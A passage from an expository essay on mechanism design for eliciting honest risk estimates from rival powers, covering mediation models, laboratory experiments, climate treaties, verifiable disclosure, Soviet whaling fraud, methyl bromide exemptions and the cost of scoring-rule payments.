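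| What a power gets from war | Rival is strong | Rival is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong power | $35bn | $70bn |
| Weak power | nothing | $35bn |

A strong power expects $52.5bn from war, so it will refuse an equal split. But if the powers agree to give more to whichever claims to be strong, a weak power will claim to be strong too.

Suppose first that the powers have an arbitrator, who needs their consent to begin but can then enforce any decision. The arbitrator hears each power in private. The plan that leads to the fewest wars gives two weak powers $50bn each, and gives a strong power $62.5bn when its rival is weak. If both report being strong, it splits the resource equally half the time and otherwise lets them fight.

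A weak power that reports honestly gets $50bn against a weak rival and $37.5bn against a strong one, for an average of $43.75bn. If it claims to be strong, it gets $62.5bn against a weak rival. Against a strong one, it either gets $50bn or fights a war that leaves it with nothing. The average payoff from lying is also $43.75bn, so it gains nothing by doing so. A strong power expects $52.5bn, just enough to make it take part. War breaks out only when both powers are strong, and then only half the time, so the chance of peace is 87.5%.

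A mediator without the power to compel can't use this plan. A strong power offered $62.5bn would realize that its rival was weak, and would fight for $70bn instead. Hörner and colleagues solve this by having the mediator sometimes hide the rival's weakness.

| Private reports | Mediator's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | $70bn to the strong power 5/8 of the time, otherwise an equal split |
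| Both strong | Equal split half the time, otherwise the mediator withdraws and they fight |

A strong power offered $70bn can't do better by fighting. If the mediator recommends an equal split, the strong power doesn't know whether its rival is weak or strong. From its point of view, the chance of meeting a weak rival and getting this recommendation was 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the chance of meeting a strong rival and getting it was 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. The rival is therefore weak with probability 3/7, and war would bring

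3/7 × $70bn + 4/7 × $35bn = $50bn.

The mediator recommends this, so the strong power has no reason to refuse. Against weak rivals it gets $70bn five times in eight and $50bn three times in eight, an average of $62.5bn, the same as under arbitration. Each power therefore expects what the arbitrator would have given it, a weak power still gains nothing by lying, and the chance of peace is again 87.5%.

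Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator does as well as the best arbitrator for all parameter values in their model. The mediator can't do better, because getting a power to accept each recommendation as it comes is harder than getting it to accept an average in advance. But she can always match the arbitrator, whose award to a strong power facing a weak one is at least half the resource and at most what the strong power would get from war. She produces the same average by sometimes recommending half the resource and sometimes recommending the war payoff.

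This depends on confidentiality. If the powers state their strength to each other, a strong power facing a weak one will never accept less than $70bn. A weak power then gains more by claiming to be strong, so to keep weak powers honest, talks between two powers that both claim strength must break down four times in five instead of one in two. Without a mediator, honest talks can therefore keep the peace at most 80% of the time. A mediator who kept no secrets would do no better.

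Mediation also depends on the mediator's readiness to withdraw. If she always recommended an equal split when both powers claimed to be strong, a weak power could expect $56.25bn from lying and $43.75bn from telling the truth. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to withdrawing is no more effective than direct talks. An arbitrator who can't commit to withdrawing is even less effective, because there is no plan that both powers would agree to enter.

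With these payoffs, hiding a rival's weakness helps only if the chance of being strong is between 40% and 57%. Above that range, a strong power is so likely to meet another strong one that it accepts an equal split without the mediator's help. Below it, a weak power is too tempted to lie. If the chance is one in three, the mediator has to withdraw whenever both powers claim to be strong and in a quarter of the cases where only one does. The chance of peace falls to 78%, even though fewer powers are strong. Direct talks can in theory achieve the same chance of peace.

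### The risk that no procedure removes

Even the best mediator in the worked case leaves a one-in-eight chance of war. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked when some procedure could remove the risk completely. They considered every procedure that ends in a settlement or war and in which each power can always secure either war or a settlement it likes at least as much as war. These procedures can include any number of offers, threats or mediators. The revelation principle let them cover all of these procedures at once.

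Rival powers may know each other's chances of winning a war but not how much it would cost the other side, or how much the other side would be willing to suffer. Britain in the 1930s, for example, was fairly well informed about Germany's armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. In such cases, a peaceful procedure always exists. If everyone knows that each side has a 50% chance of winning, an equal split gives each side what it could expect to gain from war, without the cost of fighting, so each accepts the split whatever its costs of war would be.

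However, Fey and Ramsay prove that if a power's costs might be as low as zero, every procedure free of war must have this form, with each power's expected share equal to its known chance of winning, regardless of its costs. If a procedure gave a better settlement to powers more willing to fight, all the others would pretend to be just as willing, and only some risk of war could discourage this.

They then considered powers that know each other's costs but not each other's strength. Egypt and Syria were in this position in 1973, when they had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but didn't know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Now the strongest version of each power expects to win more often than not, and the two expectations can add up to more than 100%. A settlement that always prevents war must again give every version of a power the same expected share,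 because weak versions can imitate strong ones. It must therefore give every version enough to satisfy the strongest. This is possible only if

c₁ + c₂ ≥ P₁ − P₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two powers' costs of war as fractions of the resource, P₁ is the chance of victory that the strongest version of the first power expects, and P₂ is the first power's average chance of victory against the strongest version of the second.

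The worked case has the same payoffs as a war over a resource worth $100bn, where fighting costs each side $15bn and a strong power beats a weak one 85% of the time. A strong power doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, so it expects to win 67.5% of the time. War is therefore worth $52.5bn to it after costs, and it would demand at least that much to keep the peace. Two strong powers would together demand at least $105bn, which is more than the resource is worth, so no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace.

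Fey and Ramsay point out that an outsider could cover the $5bn shortfall here, but that when war is cheap the subsidy can approach the value of the whole resource. If war cost each side $17.5bn or more, an equal split would be enough without a subsidy.

Meeting the condition doesn't mean that every procedure will keep the peace. Suppose one power knows its rival's exact chance of winning, while the rival knows only that the figure is between 40% and 80%, with every value equally likely. Some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined costs of war reach 20% of the resource. But if the procedure is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the rival, the rival will make an offer that rules out war only if those costs reach 40%.

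The two papers are compatible because they set different standards. Hörner and colleagues look for the lowest achievable risk of war and find that a mediator can reach it as well as an arbitrator can. Fey and Ramsay ask whether the risk can be zero, and in the worked case it can't. Their findings do seem to conflict on shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side separately, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s. In related work on private information about costs, Fey and Ramsay found that shuttle diplomacy has no advantage over direct talks. Hörner and colleagues explain that a rival's strength changes what a power would gain by fighting but a rival's costs don't, so a mediator has nothing useful to hide when only the costs are private.

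Evidence about a dangerous project seems more like information about strength than information about costs, because it affects what the project is worth to every power. If B had found a way to block a launch, A could also expect less from launching alone. By Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, an agreement that never breaks down could not reward either power for what it knows. The powers might therefore have to accept some risk of breakdown to give each other a reason to report honestly.

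Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can start a war alone. They note that the conclusions differ if both sides must choose war, but a power that can launch by itself does not need the other's consent.

### Mediation in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the mediator's plan in 12 sessions with 12 people each, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Players divided a resource of 100 points and earned $28 on average. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half. Everyone played 20 rounds in which opponents exchanged messages before making demands, and 20 rounds in which they privately messaged a computer that followed the best plan. The plan stayed on a screen throughout those rounds. They also played 30 rounds in which a participant was the mediator, and each person took that role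 in ten of them.

| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players admitting weakness (1/2 strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace (1/2 strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players admitting weakness (1/3 strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace (1/3 strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as willing to admit weakness to the computer as to an opponent, as the theory predicts. But mediation by the computer led to about as much peace as direct talks, and mediation by humans led to significantly less than direct talks. The human mediators earned 60 points if both players accepted a recommendation, 20 if either refused, and 40 for withdrawing. In the sessions where half the players were strong, the mediators withdrew only 36% of the time when both players claimed to be strong.

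In those sessions, honest strong players refused more than a third of the computer's recommendations of an equal split. In the worked case, a strong player gains nothing by refusing, but only because everyone is honest. If a tenth of weak powers claimed to be strong, a recommended equal split would be slightly more likely to mean that the rival is weak, and a strong power could expect $50.3bn from war. If strong powers start refusing for this reason, refusal becomes even more attractive, because accepting then makes a difference only when the rival is weak, which is when a strong power prefers to fight. Casella and colleagues prove that if strong players expect any lying at all, it is best for them always to refuse. Even if everyone is honest, another equilibrium exists in which strong players refuse because they expect other strong players to refuse.

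Given how much people lied, the theory therefore predicts even less peace than the experiment found. Strong players accepted nearly 60% of equal splits, but by this reasoning they should have accepted none. Dislike of risk could explain this, but the researchers found little sign of it in the players' other choices. A simpler explanation is that mistakes cost players little. In an earlier version of the paper, Casella and colleagues report that two-thirds of weak players lost no more than 5% of their earnings by departing from their best strategy. Together, the players' mistakes had a much larger effect on peace.

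Governments have more at stake than students playing for $28, but expert advice would not remove this weakness, because a government that suspected even a little lying would be right to refuse.

A mediator could make the plan less vulnerable to lying by accepting a lower chance of peace. In the worked case, she might recommend an equal split to a quarter of mismatched pairs instead of three-eighths, and to two-fifths of strong pairs instead of half. This lowers the chance of peace from 87.5% to 85%. But a strong power offered an equal split would then expect only $48.5bn from war, and should still accept even if up to a third of weak powers lie. In the laboratory, 43% of weak players either lied to the computer or stayed silent. A mediator could also hide nothing, which lowers the chance of peace to 80% but makes strong powers' acceptance less sensitive to small amounts of lying.

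### Treaties about a shared harm

A country can sometimes refuse an agreement without a fight and still benefit from it, as when other countries cut their emissions and it enjoys the cooler climate. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2016), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, study treaties among countries that have private information and can't be forced to join. In an earlier discussion paper, *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (2012), they distinguish two ways to free ride: joining but doing too little, and staying out altogether. Measures to stop members from doing too little tend to encourage countries to stay out.

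Suppose ten countries could each carry out a program of cuts worth $1bn to every country. The program costs $4bn in five of them and $8bn in the others, and only the country itself knows its cost. None would act alone. If all ten act, each low-cost country gains a net $6bn and each high-cost country a net $2bn. A treaty could ensure that every member acts by fining any that doesn't slightly more than $7bn. But a country that never ratifies pays no fine, and if the other nine act, it gets $9bn at no cost. For a high-cost country, that is $7bn more than it would gain by joining.

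A less demanding treaty could offer a *menu*, a short list of options for each member to choose from. Suppose each member either carries out the program or pays $3bn to those that do. The low-cost countries act and the high-cost ones pay, so each country's choice shows whether its costs are high or low, and nobody has to ask for an estimate. A high-cost country now gains only $3bn by staying out of the treaty, and a low-cost one gains nothing. However, the group gives up five programs that would each have cost $8bn and brought $10bn in benefits.

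Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that the best treaty must make this kind of trade-off, and that a simple menu can come close to it. They trace the remaining inefficiency to what countries expect to happen if one of them refuses. In the example, all ten countries would join if they believed that one refusal would end the treaty. But the other nine would still gain by going ahead, so they would probably not carry out that threat. The abstract of the published article, *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements*, adds that limits on enforcement and commitment can weaken the menu and make "business as usual" more likely.

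A treaty to refrain from a dangerous project has the same difficulty, because a power that stays out is protected from the others' launches and keeps the right to launch the project itself.

### Who could mediate

Hörner and colleagues assume a mediator who favors neither power, has no information of her own, and has no money or force. Third-party states such as the United States rarely fit this description, but single states account for less than a third of mediators in international conflicts, according to the paper. Hörner and colleagues also cite a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1990.

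The largest powers would have trouble finding a suitable mediator. Their intelligence services would try to learn what the others had told the mediator, and a strong power that discovered its rival's weakness would refuse an equal split. Most people and organizations with enough standing to mediate also depend on one of the powers for money, security or access.

The mediator's threat to withdraw may be harder to believe than her promise of secrecy. Casella and colleagues suggest that professional mediators can make such a commitment credible because they have reputations to protect. But when two honest powers have both claimed to be strong and the mediator withdraws, each can infer that the other is strong. They would get $35bn each from war and $50bn each from an equal split, so both would do better to resume talks without her. In the model they fight anyway, because each expects the other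 to attack. If the powers expected to resume talks, weak powers would no longer fear claiming to be strong.

### Replacing the mediator with a computation

The parties can do some of a mediator's work themselves. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more participants can exchange private messages to reproduce the recommendations of a mediator who coordinates their actions. In 2003, Elchanan Ben-Porath extended results of this kind to participants with private information and to groups as small as three, provided that they can threaten to fall back on an outcome that each likes less. Ittai Abraham and co-authors used cryptographic methods in 2006 to handle participants who cheat together. The three powers are too few for Bárány's method but might use Ben-Porath's, since the breakdown of talks could serve as the threat.

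Cryptographers call such methods *secure multi-party computation*. Participants jointly calculate a result from their private numbers, and nobody learns anything beyond the result. A simple version could find the mean of the three powers' reports. Each power splits its number into three random parts, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
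| A's report | 57 | −90 | 37 | 4 |
| B's report | −21 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| C's report | 40 | 33 | −65 | 8 |
| Sum | 76 | −45 | −13 | 18 |

Each power then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 18, so the mean is 6%, although no power has seen another's report. A can still subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C reported a total of 14. More elaborate methods could reveal only whether the mean was below 5%.

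The computation can't verify the reports, so A can still get the project approved by entering a lower number. Secrecy encourages honesty only when the procedure already makes honesty worthwhile and its incentives depend on hiding information, as in the mediator's plan.

*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) combines this kind of computation with peer prediction. Its example is a company that buys diagnoses of medical images from two hospitals when nobody knows the correct answers. The company sends the images to each hospital in a different random order. Each hospital encrypts its answers and commits to them so that it can't change them later. The hospitals then jointly calculate their payment by one of the many-question methods, and only then release the keys that let the company read the answers. The company and both hospitals have paid deposits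 into a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a shared network of computers, and a party caught cheating loses its deposit.

With large enough deposits, following this protocol honestly is the only equilibrium that no group of participants would want to leave. But the proof assumes that the hospitals don't know each other's identities at the start and that nobody can make side payments afterwards with the help of an outside judge. It also requires at least two similar questions. Three rival powers judging one project meet none of these conditions.

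The smart contract is also an enforcer, since it can confiscate money. Kong and colleagues say they need it because one party to an exchange may get what it wants and then stop. Without further assumptions, no protocol can guarantee a completely fair exchange unless the parties have someone they trust. Their contract works as long as most of the computers on the network follow its rules. A power might control enough of them to change the result, and it could launch even after losing its deposit.

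### Disclosing only to a power that has committed itself

A power may keep its information secret because it fears how a rival would use it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton analyze games in which players can commit to revealing what they know only if the others have made suitable commitments in return. The players they have in mind are computer programs that can inspect one another's code and so see what the others have committed to do. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which such commitments lead to efficient outcomes without a mediator.

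In the worked case, each power could commit to revealing its true strength and accepting a fixed division if its rival made the same commitment, and to fighting if its rival refused. Two equal powers would split the resource, and a strong power facing a weak one would get $70bn. A weak power would expect $40bn if it took part and $17.5bn if it refused, while a strong power would expect $60bn if it took part and $52.5bn if it refused, so both would take part and they would never fight.

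This is consistent with Fey and Ramsay, whose result depends on a weak power being able to pass for a strong one. Here a power can stay silent but can't disclose a false strength. To use such a scheme, each power would need proof that its rival's disclosures were true and a way to see that the rival was bound to act on them.

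## Asking for evidence and costly acts instead of estimates

Skeptics of the methods described so far would mainly ask to see A's test results, or watch what A is willing to give up. They would then form their own estimate of the project's danger instead of asking A for one. Nobody would have to design a payment or a voting rule that makes honesty worthwhile.

### Why governments discount one another's words

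Because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fail to find it. Optimism on both sides isn't a sufficient explanation, because two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, an argument Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a war by sharing it.

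Fearon's explanation is that governments also want good terms. A government may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight in order to win concessions. It may also hide them, to keep the advantage of surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor. In his model, one state seizes part of what is in dispute and the other decides whether to fight. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for changes nothing, because it would make whichever announcement led the first to take least, whatever its real intentions. (The proof sets aside cases in which the first state chooses its demand at random.)

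In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they knew Russia had reason to say it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, their own foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor was hiding how firmly he backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany found it harder to back down.

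### Acts that would cost a liar more

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might deter a less determined or less capable state from sending it. His examples include mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public threats that leaders could not back down from without political damage at home. The same condition applies to a power that wants to convince others that a project is dangerous.

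Suppose the group will stop the project if B convinces the others that the risk is high, which would save B $50bn. B also has a smaller program of its own that uses the same technique, and it can close that program for good. The program would gain B $80bn if the technique is safe and cost it $920bn if it is catastrophic. If B believes the probability of catastrophe is p, the program is worth, in billions of dollars,

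80(1 − p) − 920p = 80 − 1,000p.

At a belief of 6%, the program is worth $20bn to B, so closing it to save $50bn makes sense. At a belief of 2%, it is worth $60bn, and B would rather keep it. If B closes the program, the others can therefore conclude that B is worried. In general, an act distinguishes the two cases when

cost if the risk seems high < value of convincing the others < cost if the risk seems low.

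B doesn't have to close the whole program. Closing slightly more than five-sixths of it would cost B about $17bn if it really believes the figure is 6%, but just over $50bn if it believes 2%, which is enough to deter a bluff.

The size of the sacrifice matters less than how it varies with belief. If B gave away $40bn in cash, it would lose the same amount and find the gift worthwhile at either belief, so the others would learn nothing about which belief it held. The others also have to know what B is giving up. If B's program had run into technical trouble and was worth only $20bn even at a belief of 2%, B would gladly close it to stop a rival.

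A power that wants to show that the risk is *low* needs to do something that would hurt it if the risk were high. A could promise to pay B and C $3tn after a catastrophe. If approval is worth $200bn to A, the promise is worth making if A believes the risk is 4%, when the expected cost is $120bn, but not if A believes it is 8%, when the expected cost is $240bn. But B and C would have to believe that A could and would pay, even though nobody could force it to. A could instead hold a large open-air trial near its own cities, which would be more convincing but might cause the disaster that the powers are trying to avoid. Fearon notes the same problem with military signals such as mobilizing troops, which are convincing because they create a real risk of war.

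### Evidence that a power can withhold but not forge

Sometimes a power can show what it knows. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if others can verify what a party discloses, and know that it has something to disclose, it will end up disclosing everything. They had in mind cases such as a seller who knows the quality of his goods, but the argument also applies to secret test results.

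Suppose A has run a contained trial that puts the risk at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10%, each equally likely beforehand. A wants the others' estimate to be as low as possible. A can publish the result or keep it secret, but can't alter it.

| Results A might keep secret | What the others infer from silence | Results A would rather publish |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | 2%, 4% |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | 6% |
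| 8%, 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | None, but silence no longer hides anything |

If A would publish its better results, B and C can infer from its silence that its results are worse than those. A then has a reason to publish the best of the remaining results too, and this repeats until B and C treat silence as a sign of the worst result. They can draw these conclusions without asking A for an opinion.

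Ronald Dye replied in 1985 that the argument breaks down if a party may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A's trial produced no usable result. If A hides only results of 8% and 10%, the others respond to silence with an estimate of

(0.5 × 6% + 0.1 × 8% + 0.1 × 10%) / 0.7 = 6.9%.

A will publish a result of 6%, which is lower than the others would estimate if A published nothing, and hide a result of 8% or 10%. A can hide bad results because the others know it may not have a result at all. Even if there is only a 10% chance that A has no result, it can hide a result of 10%, and the others will estimate 8.6%.

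The powers could remove this excuse by registering every trial before it begins, as medical researchers do, so that a missing result would count against the power that ran the trial. They would have to register all their trials, because otherwise a power could run several and publish only the best result. In the worked case for peer prediction, a study of a dangerous project wrongly came out "low" 20% of the time. If A secretly ran five such studies, it would have a 67% chance of getting at least one "low" result to publish.

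A power may also keep good news secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, it might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this. But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. Test results can pose the same problem if they reveal how a power's technology works. If A withholds such results, it might be hiding either an alarming finding or a design worth stealing.

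B and C's own research would help, because they want to publish alarming results as much as A wants to publish reassuring ones. If they have run similar trials, A gains little by hiding its own. Their research doesn't help with evidence that only A has.

### When plain words are enough

Fearon's finding that words alone carry no information applies to a dispute over one issue. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) shows that they can be informative when two issues are at stake, because a power that admits it cares little about one makes its demand on the other more believable. In Vienna in 1961, for example, Kennedy distinguished for Khrushchev between Berlin, where the United States would not make concessions, and Laos, where it was still negotiating.

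In Trager's worked example, a power values peace at 50 if it gets its way on both issues, and values war at 20. Giving way lowers the value of peace by 35 on an issue it considers important and by 5 on one it doesn't, so it will fight only over an important issue. Its rival is similar, but giving way on an important issue lowers its value of peace by only 15. Each side thinks there is a 60% chance that any given issue is important to the other.

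Suppose only the first issue is important to the power. If it says so, the rival gives way on that issue and keeps the other, and the power gets 45. If it claims that both are important, the rival gives way on both 64% of the time. Otherwise the rival gives way on neither, and they fight. On average, the lie brings

0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2,

so the power does better to be honest. A power that considers neither issue important still claims that both are, and Trager proves that some lying always remains in this model. Even so, hearing that both issues are important raises the rival's estimate that this is true from 36% to 69%.

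A power gains from honesty only if the rival is likely enough to stand firm. With these numbers, a power that cares about one issue would demand both if the rival gave way more than five-sixths of the time. Talk can therefore become less informative as a rival becomes more accommodating. In another of Trager's examples, the chance of war falls as the rival grows more willing to give way on one issue, then jumps from below 40% to above 60% when the power's statements become less precise. There is also always an equilibrium in which statements convey no information. If each side treats any offer to compromise as weakness, neither makes one, so they don't find out that they were mistaken.

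Trager's model covers what powers would fight for, not how dangerous they think a project is. But he cites a more general finding by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that talk about several issues can be informative when talk about one cannot. Suppose C wants to delay two designs and would call both deadly. If the group has only one inspection team and asks which design needs it more, C can't exaggerate the danger of one without playing down the other. C's answer may then be honest, though it won't reveal whether either risk is above 5%.

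Consulting a second expert can also help. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that when two equally informed experts speak in turn, a decision-maker always gains by hearing both if they are biased in opposite directions, and may learn the whole truth if she lets them rebut each other. If they are biased in the same direction, she learns no more from both than from the less biased one alone.

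Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal everything they know when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the powers must choose how much to protect both the ozone layer and the monsoon. B wants more protection for the ozone layer than the group does but agrees with the group about the monsoon, while C wants more for the monsoon but agrees about the ozone layer. If the group relies on B for the facts about the monsoon and on C for the facts about the ozone layer, neither has a reason to lie. An expert who wants the same amount of extra protection for both can still be honest about which needs more and by how much.

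Both results assume that the experts know all the relevant facts, but A, B and C do not. The only question here is whether to launch, so there is also no second dimension on which A and the group would agree.

### Soviet whaling returns

The International Whaling Commission limited catches and required its members to report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. For decades it relied on these reports, though the members had a stake in its decisions. The Soviet Union falsified its reports for about thirty years from 1948. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) compares the Soviet reports with the true figures, many of them from formerly secret industry documents.

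| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, all species | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific, all species | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The North Pacific total includes an estimate for years without true data. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, published in the commission's journal, gives a minimum of 190,183 whales. The fleets had strong reasons to cheat. The state set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and it paid crews bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salaries for meeting those targets. In 1966, one fleet's inspectors counted 4,391 illegal kills out of 6,006, and the fleet still missed its target.

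The false reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to encourage them to take smaller females instead. The Soviet fleets had already severely depleted the females.

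In the 1950s, Soviet delegates spoke in favor of conservation, voted for lower whaling limits and criticized countries that objected. Other countries could infer little from this, because a country that ignores a limit loses nothing by voting for it. In 1960, Norwegian whalers suggested among themselves that the Soviet Union supported the limits only to restrain its competitors. Norway did not raise the charge at the commission because it feared that the Soviet Union would walk out. The whaling convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations.

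Comparing countries' whaling reports cast doubt on the Soviet figures but did not reveal the true catch. In the early 1960s, the International Whaling Commission asked three scientists to assess the Antarctic whale stocks. Other countries' reports showed whales becoming smaller and harder to find, while the Soviet figures followed no consistent pattern. A Soviet captain told one of the scientists, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on the Soviet figures. The three left most of the Soviet data out of their analysis, but they could not know how many whales the Soviet fleets had really killed.

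Norway proposed international observers in 1954. Accepting them would have been a good signal of honesty, since an honest fleet would have lost little by it and the Soviet fleets a great deal. A secret Soviet report from 1961 put illegal kills at 60% of the Soviet catch in the Antarctic, and predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch if observers came. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, the other members should have inferred that a reluctant country was cheating. But the Soviet Union never openly refused. It argued that observers would be useless while some whaling countries were outside the convention, and later that the members had to renegotiate national quotas first. Japan also helped to delay the scheme, and other countries were quarrelling over quotas too, so the members could not identify the worst offender by its reluctance.

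The observer scheme finally began in 1972, and large-scale illegal catches stopped. The commission measured catches in blue whale units, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. In the last season before observers arrived, the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took about 2,134 units against a quota of less than 1,000. A catch that large means the whales had not run out, so the observers probably deserve much of the credit for ending the illegal catches.

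Some cheating continued, partly because of who the observers were. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that observers knew about and were complicit in at least some of the later illegal catches. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes a Japanese observer who drank vodka and missed, or chose to miss, an illegally caught blue whale. The Soviet Union's own inspectors had been aboard its ships for years, but Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, found that they mostly helped the fleets meet their targets. If A, B and C exchanged inspectors, it would therefore matter whether B's inspectors could gain from A's launch.

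Russian scientists revealed the full scale of the fraud only after the Cold War. Clapham explains that the whalers had secretly kept careful records of their true catches. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko found that only 153 of the 5,536 female sperm whales that one Soviet fleet killed in the Southern Hemisphere before 1972 had reached the legal length. They used such figures to show that Japan had falsified its own reports, but the comparison came decades too late to affect the catch limits.

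### Claims of need for methyl bromide

A government's claim to need something is harder to check than the number and size of whales, which an observer on deck can record. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, have had to judge such claims about methyl bromide, a gas that growers use to fumigate soil and stored crops. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most purposes by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, but either could ask for exemptions for "critical" uses.

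A government could get an exemption only if lack of the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user had no feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment, according to *Critical Use Exemption Information* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Stating how much the gas was worth to it was not enough. A draft handbook by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes the government responsible for supplying enough information for a committee of experts to assess both conditions. If the government doesn't make its case, the committee can recommend less than the government asked for or send the request back with questions.

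UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) records the amounts that developed countries requested and received. The approval for 2025 comes from a later decision published by UNEP.

| Year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
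| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

In 2006, the Congressional Research Service reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective substitutes for every use in the near term, and that growers said they might have to use costlier, less effective treatments. Within eight years, requests had fallen by 97% from their 2005 level.

Most of this decline came from governments asking for less, and the committee's cuts explain only a small part. Even in 2005, the parties approved 86% of what governments requested, and EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* puts the approved share of American requests at about 90% up to then. Substitutes improved, but the procedure probably reduced requests too. The committee used the last approved amount as the baseline for each new request, and the parties had agreed to avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances.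 Governments also had to explain why their growers could not use methods that worked elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether the early requests were exaggerated. The United States asked for 10,754 tonnes for 2005, received approval for 9,553 and reported using 7,170. The request was about 50% more than reported use, but American companies' private stocks also fell by about 3,000 tonnes that year. If growers used that gas for the same crops, their total use was close to the request. UNEP warns that stocks make it difficult to judge how quickly users have adopted alternatives.

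B and C could review A's claim to a $200bn benefit in a similar way. They can't check the figure itself, but they could require A to show that no safer project would provide most of the same benefit. Unlike the methyl bromide committee, they couldn't compare each year's request with what had happened since the last one, because an irreversible launch gets only one review.

Canada was the last developed country still asking for an exemption to use methyl bromide. It wanted the exemption for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government did not accept the main substitutes because of concerns about groundwater. The committee recommended the full 2.85 tonnes it requested for 2025. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025),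 a notice on the trade site Farms.com.

Actual use may be higher than the near-zero requests suggest, because only governments that apply for exemptions must report their stocks. The committee does not know what happened to the stocks of countries that have stopped applying. It estimates that unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, some 350 times Canada's last request.

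## Whether payments can outweigh what a power stands to gain

If A will not publish its findings, B and C must either ignore what A knows or find a way to get an honest estimate from A. Paying for honesty is the most direct way, but supporters and critics disagree about whether any payment could be large enough when a great power has this much at stake.

### The price of outbidding A

Suppose A believes the risk is 4%, and B and C honestly report 6% and 8%. A then gains $200bn by reporting just under 1%. To deter this lie with a score alone, the payer has to make lying cost A at least $200bn on average. The table gives the scale k that each rule needs, and how much less an honest A would then receive than it would for a perfect forecast.

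| Rule | Average cost of the lie | Scale needed | Deduction if the launch is safe | Deduction after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0009k | $222tn | $0.4tn | $205tn |
| Logarithmic | 0.026k | $7.7tn | $0.3tn | $25tn |

The quadratic scale is higher than the $208tn that would deter a report of 0.9%, because the smallest lie that works also costs the liar the least. The scale equals about two years of world output, which is somewhat more than $100tn a year.

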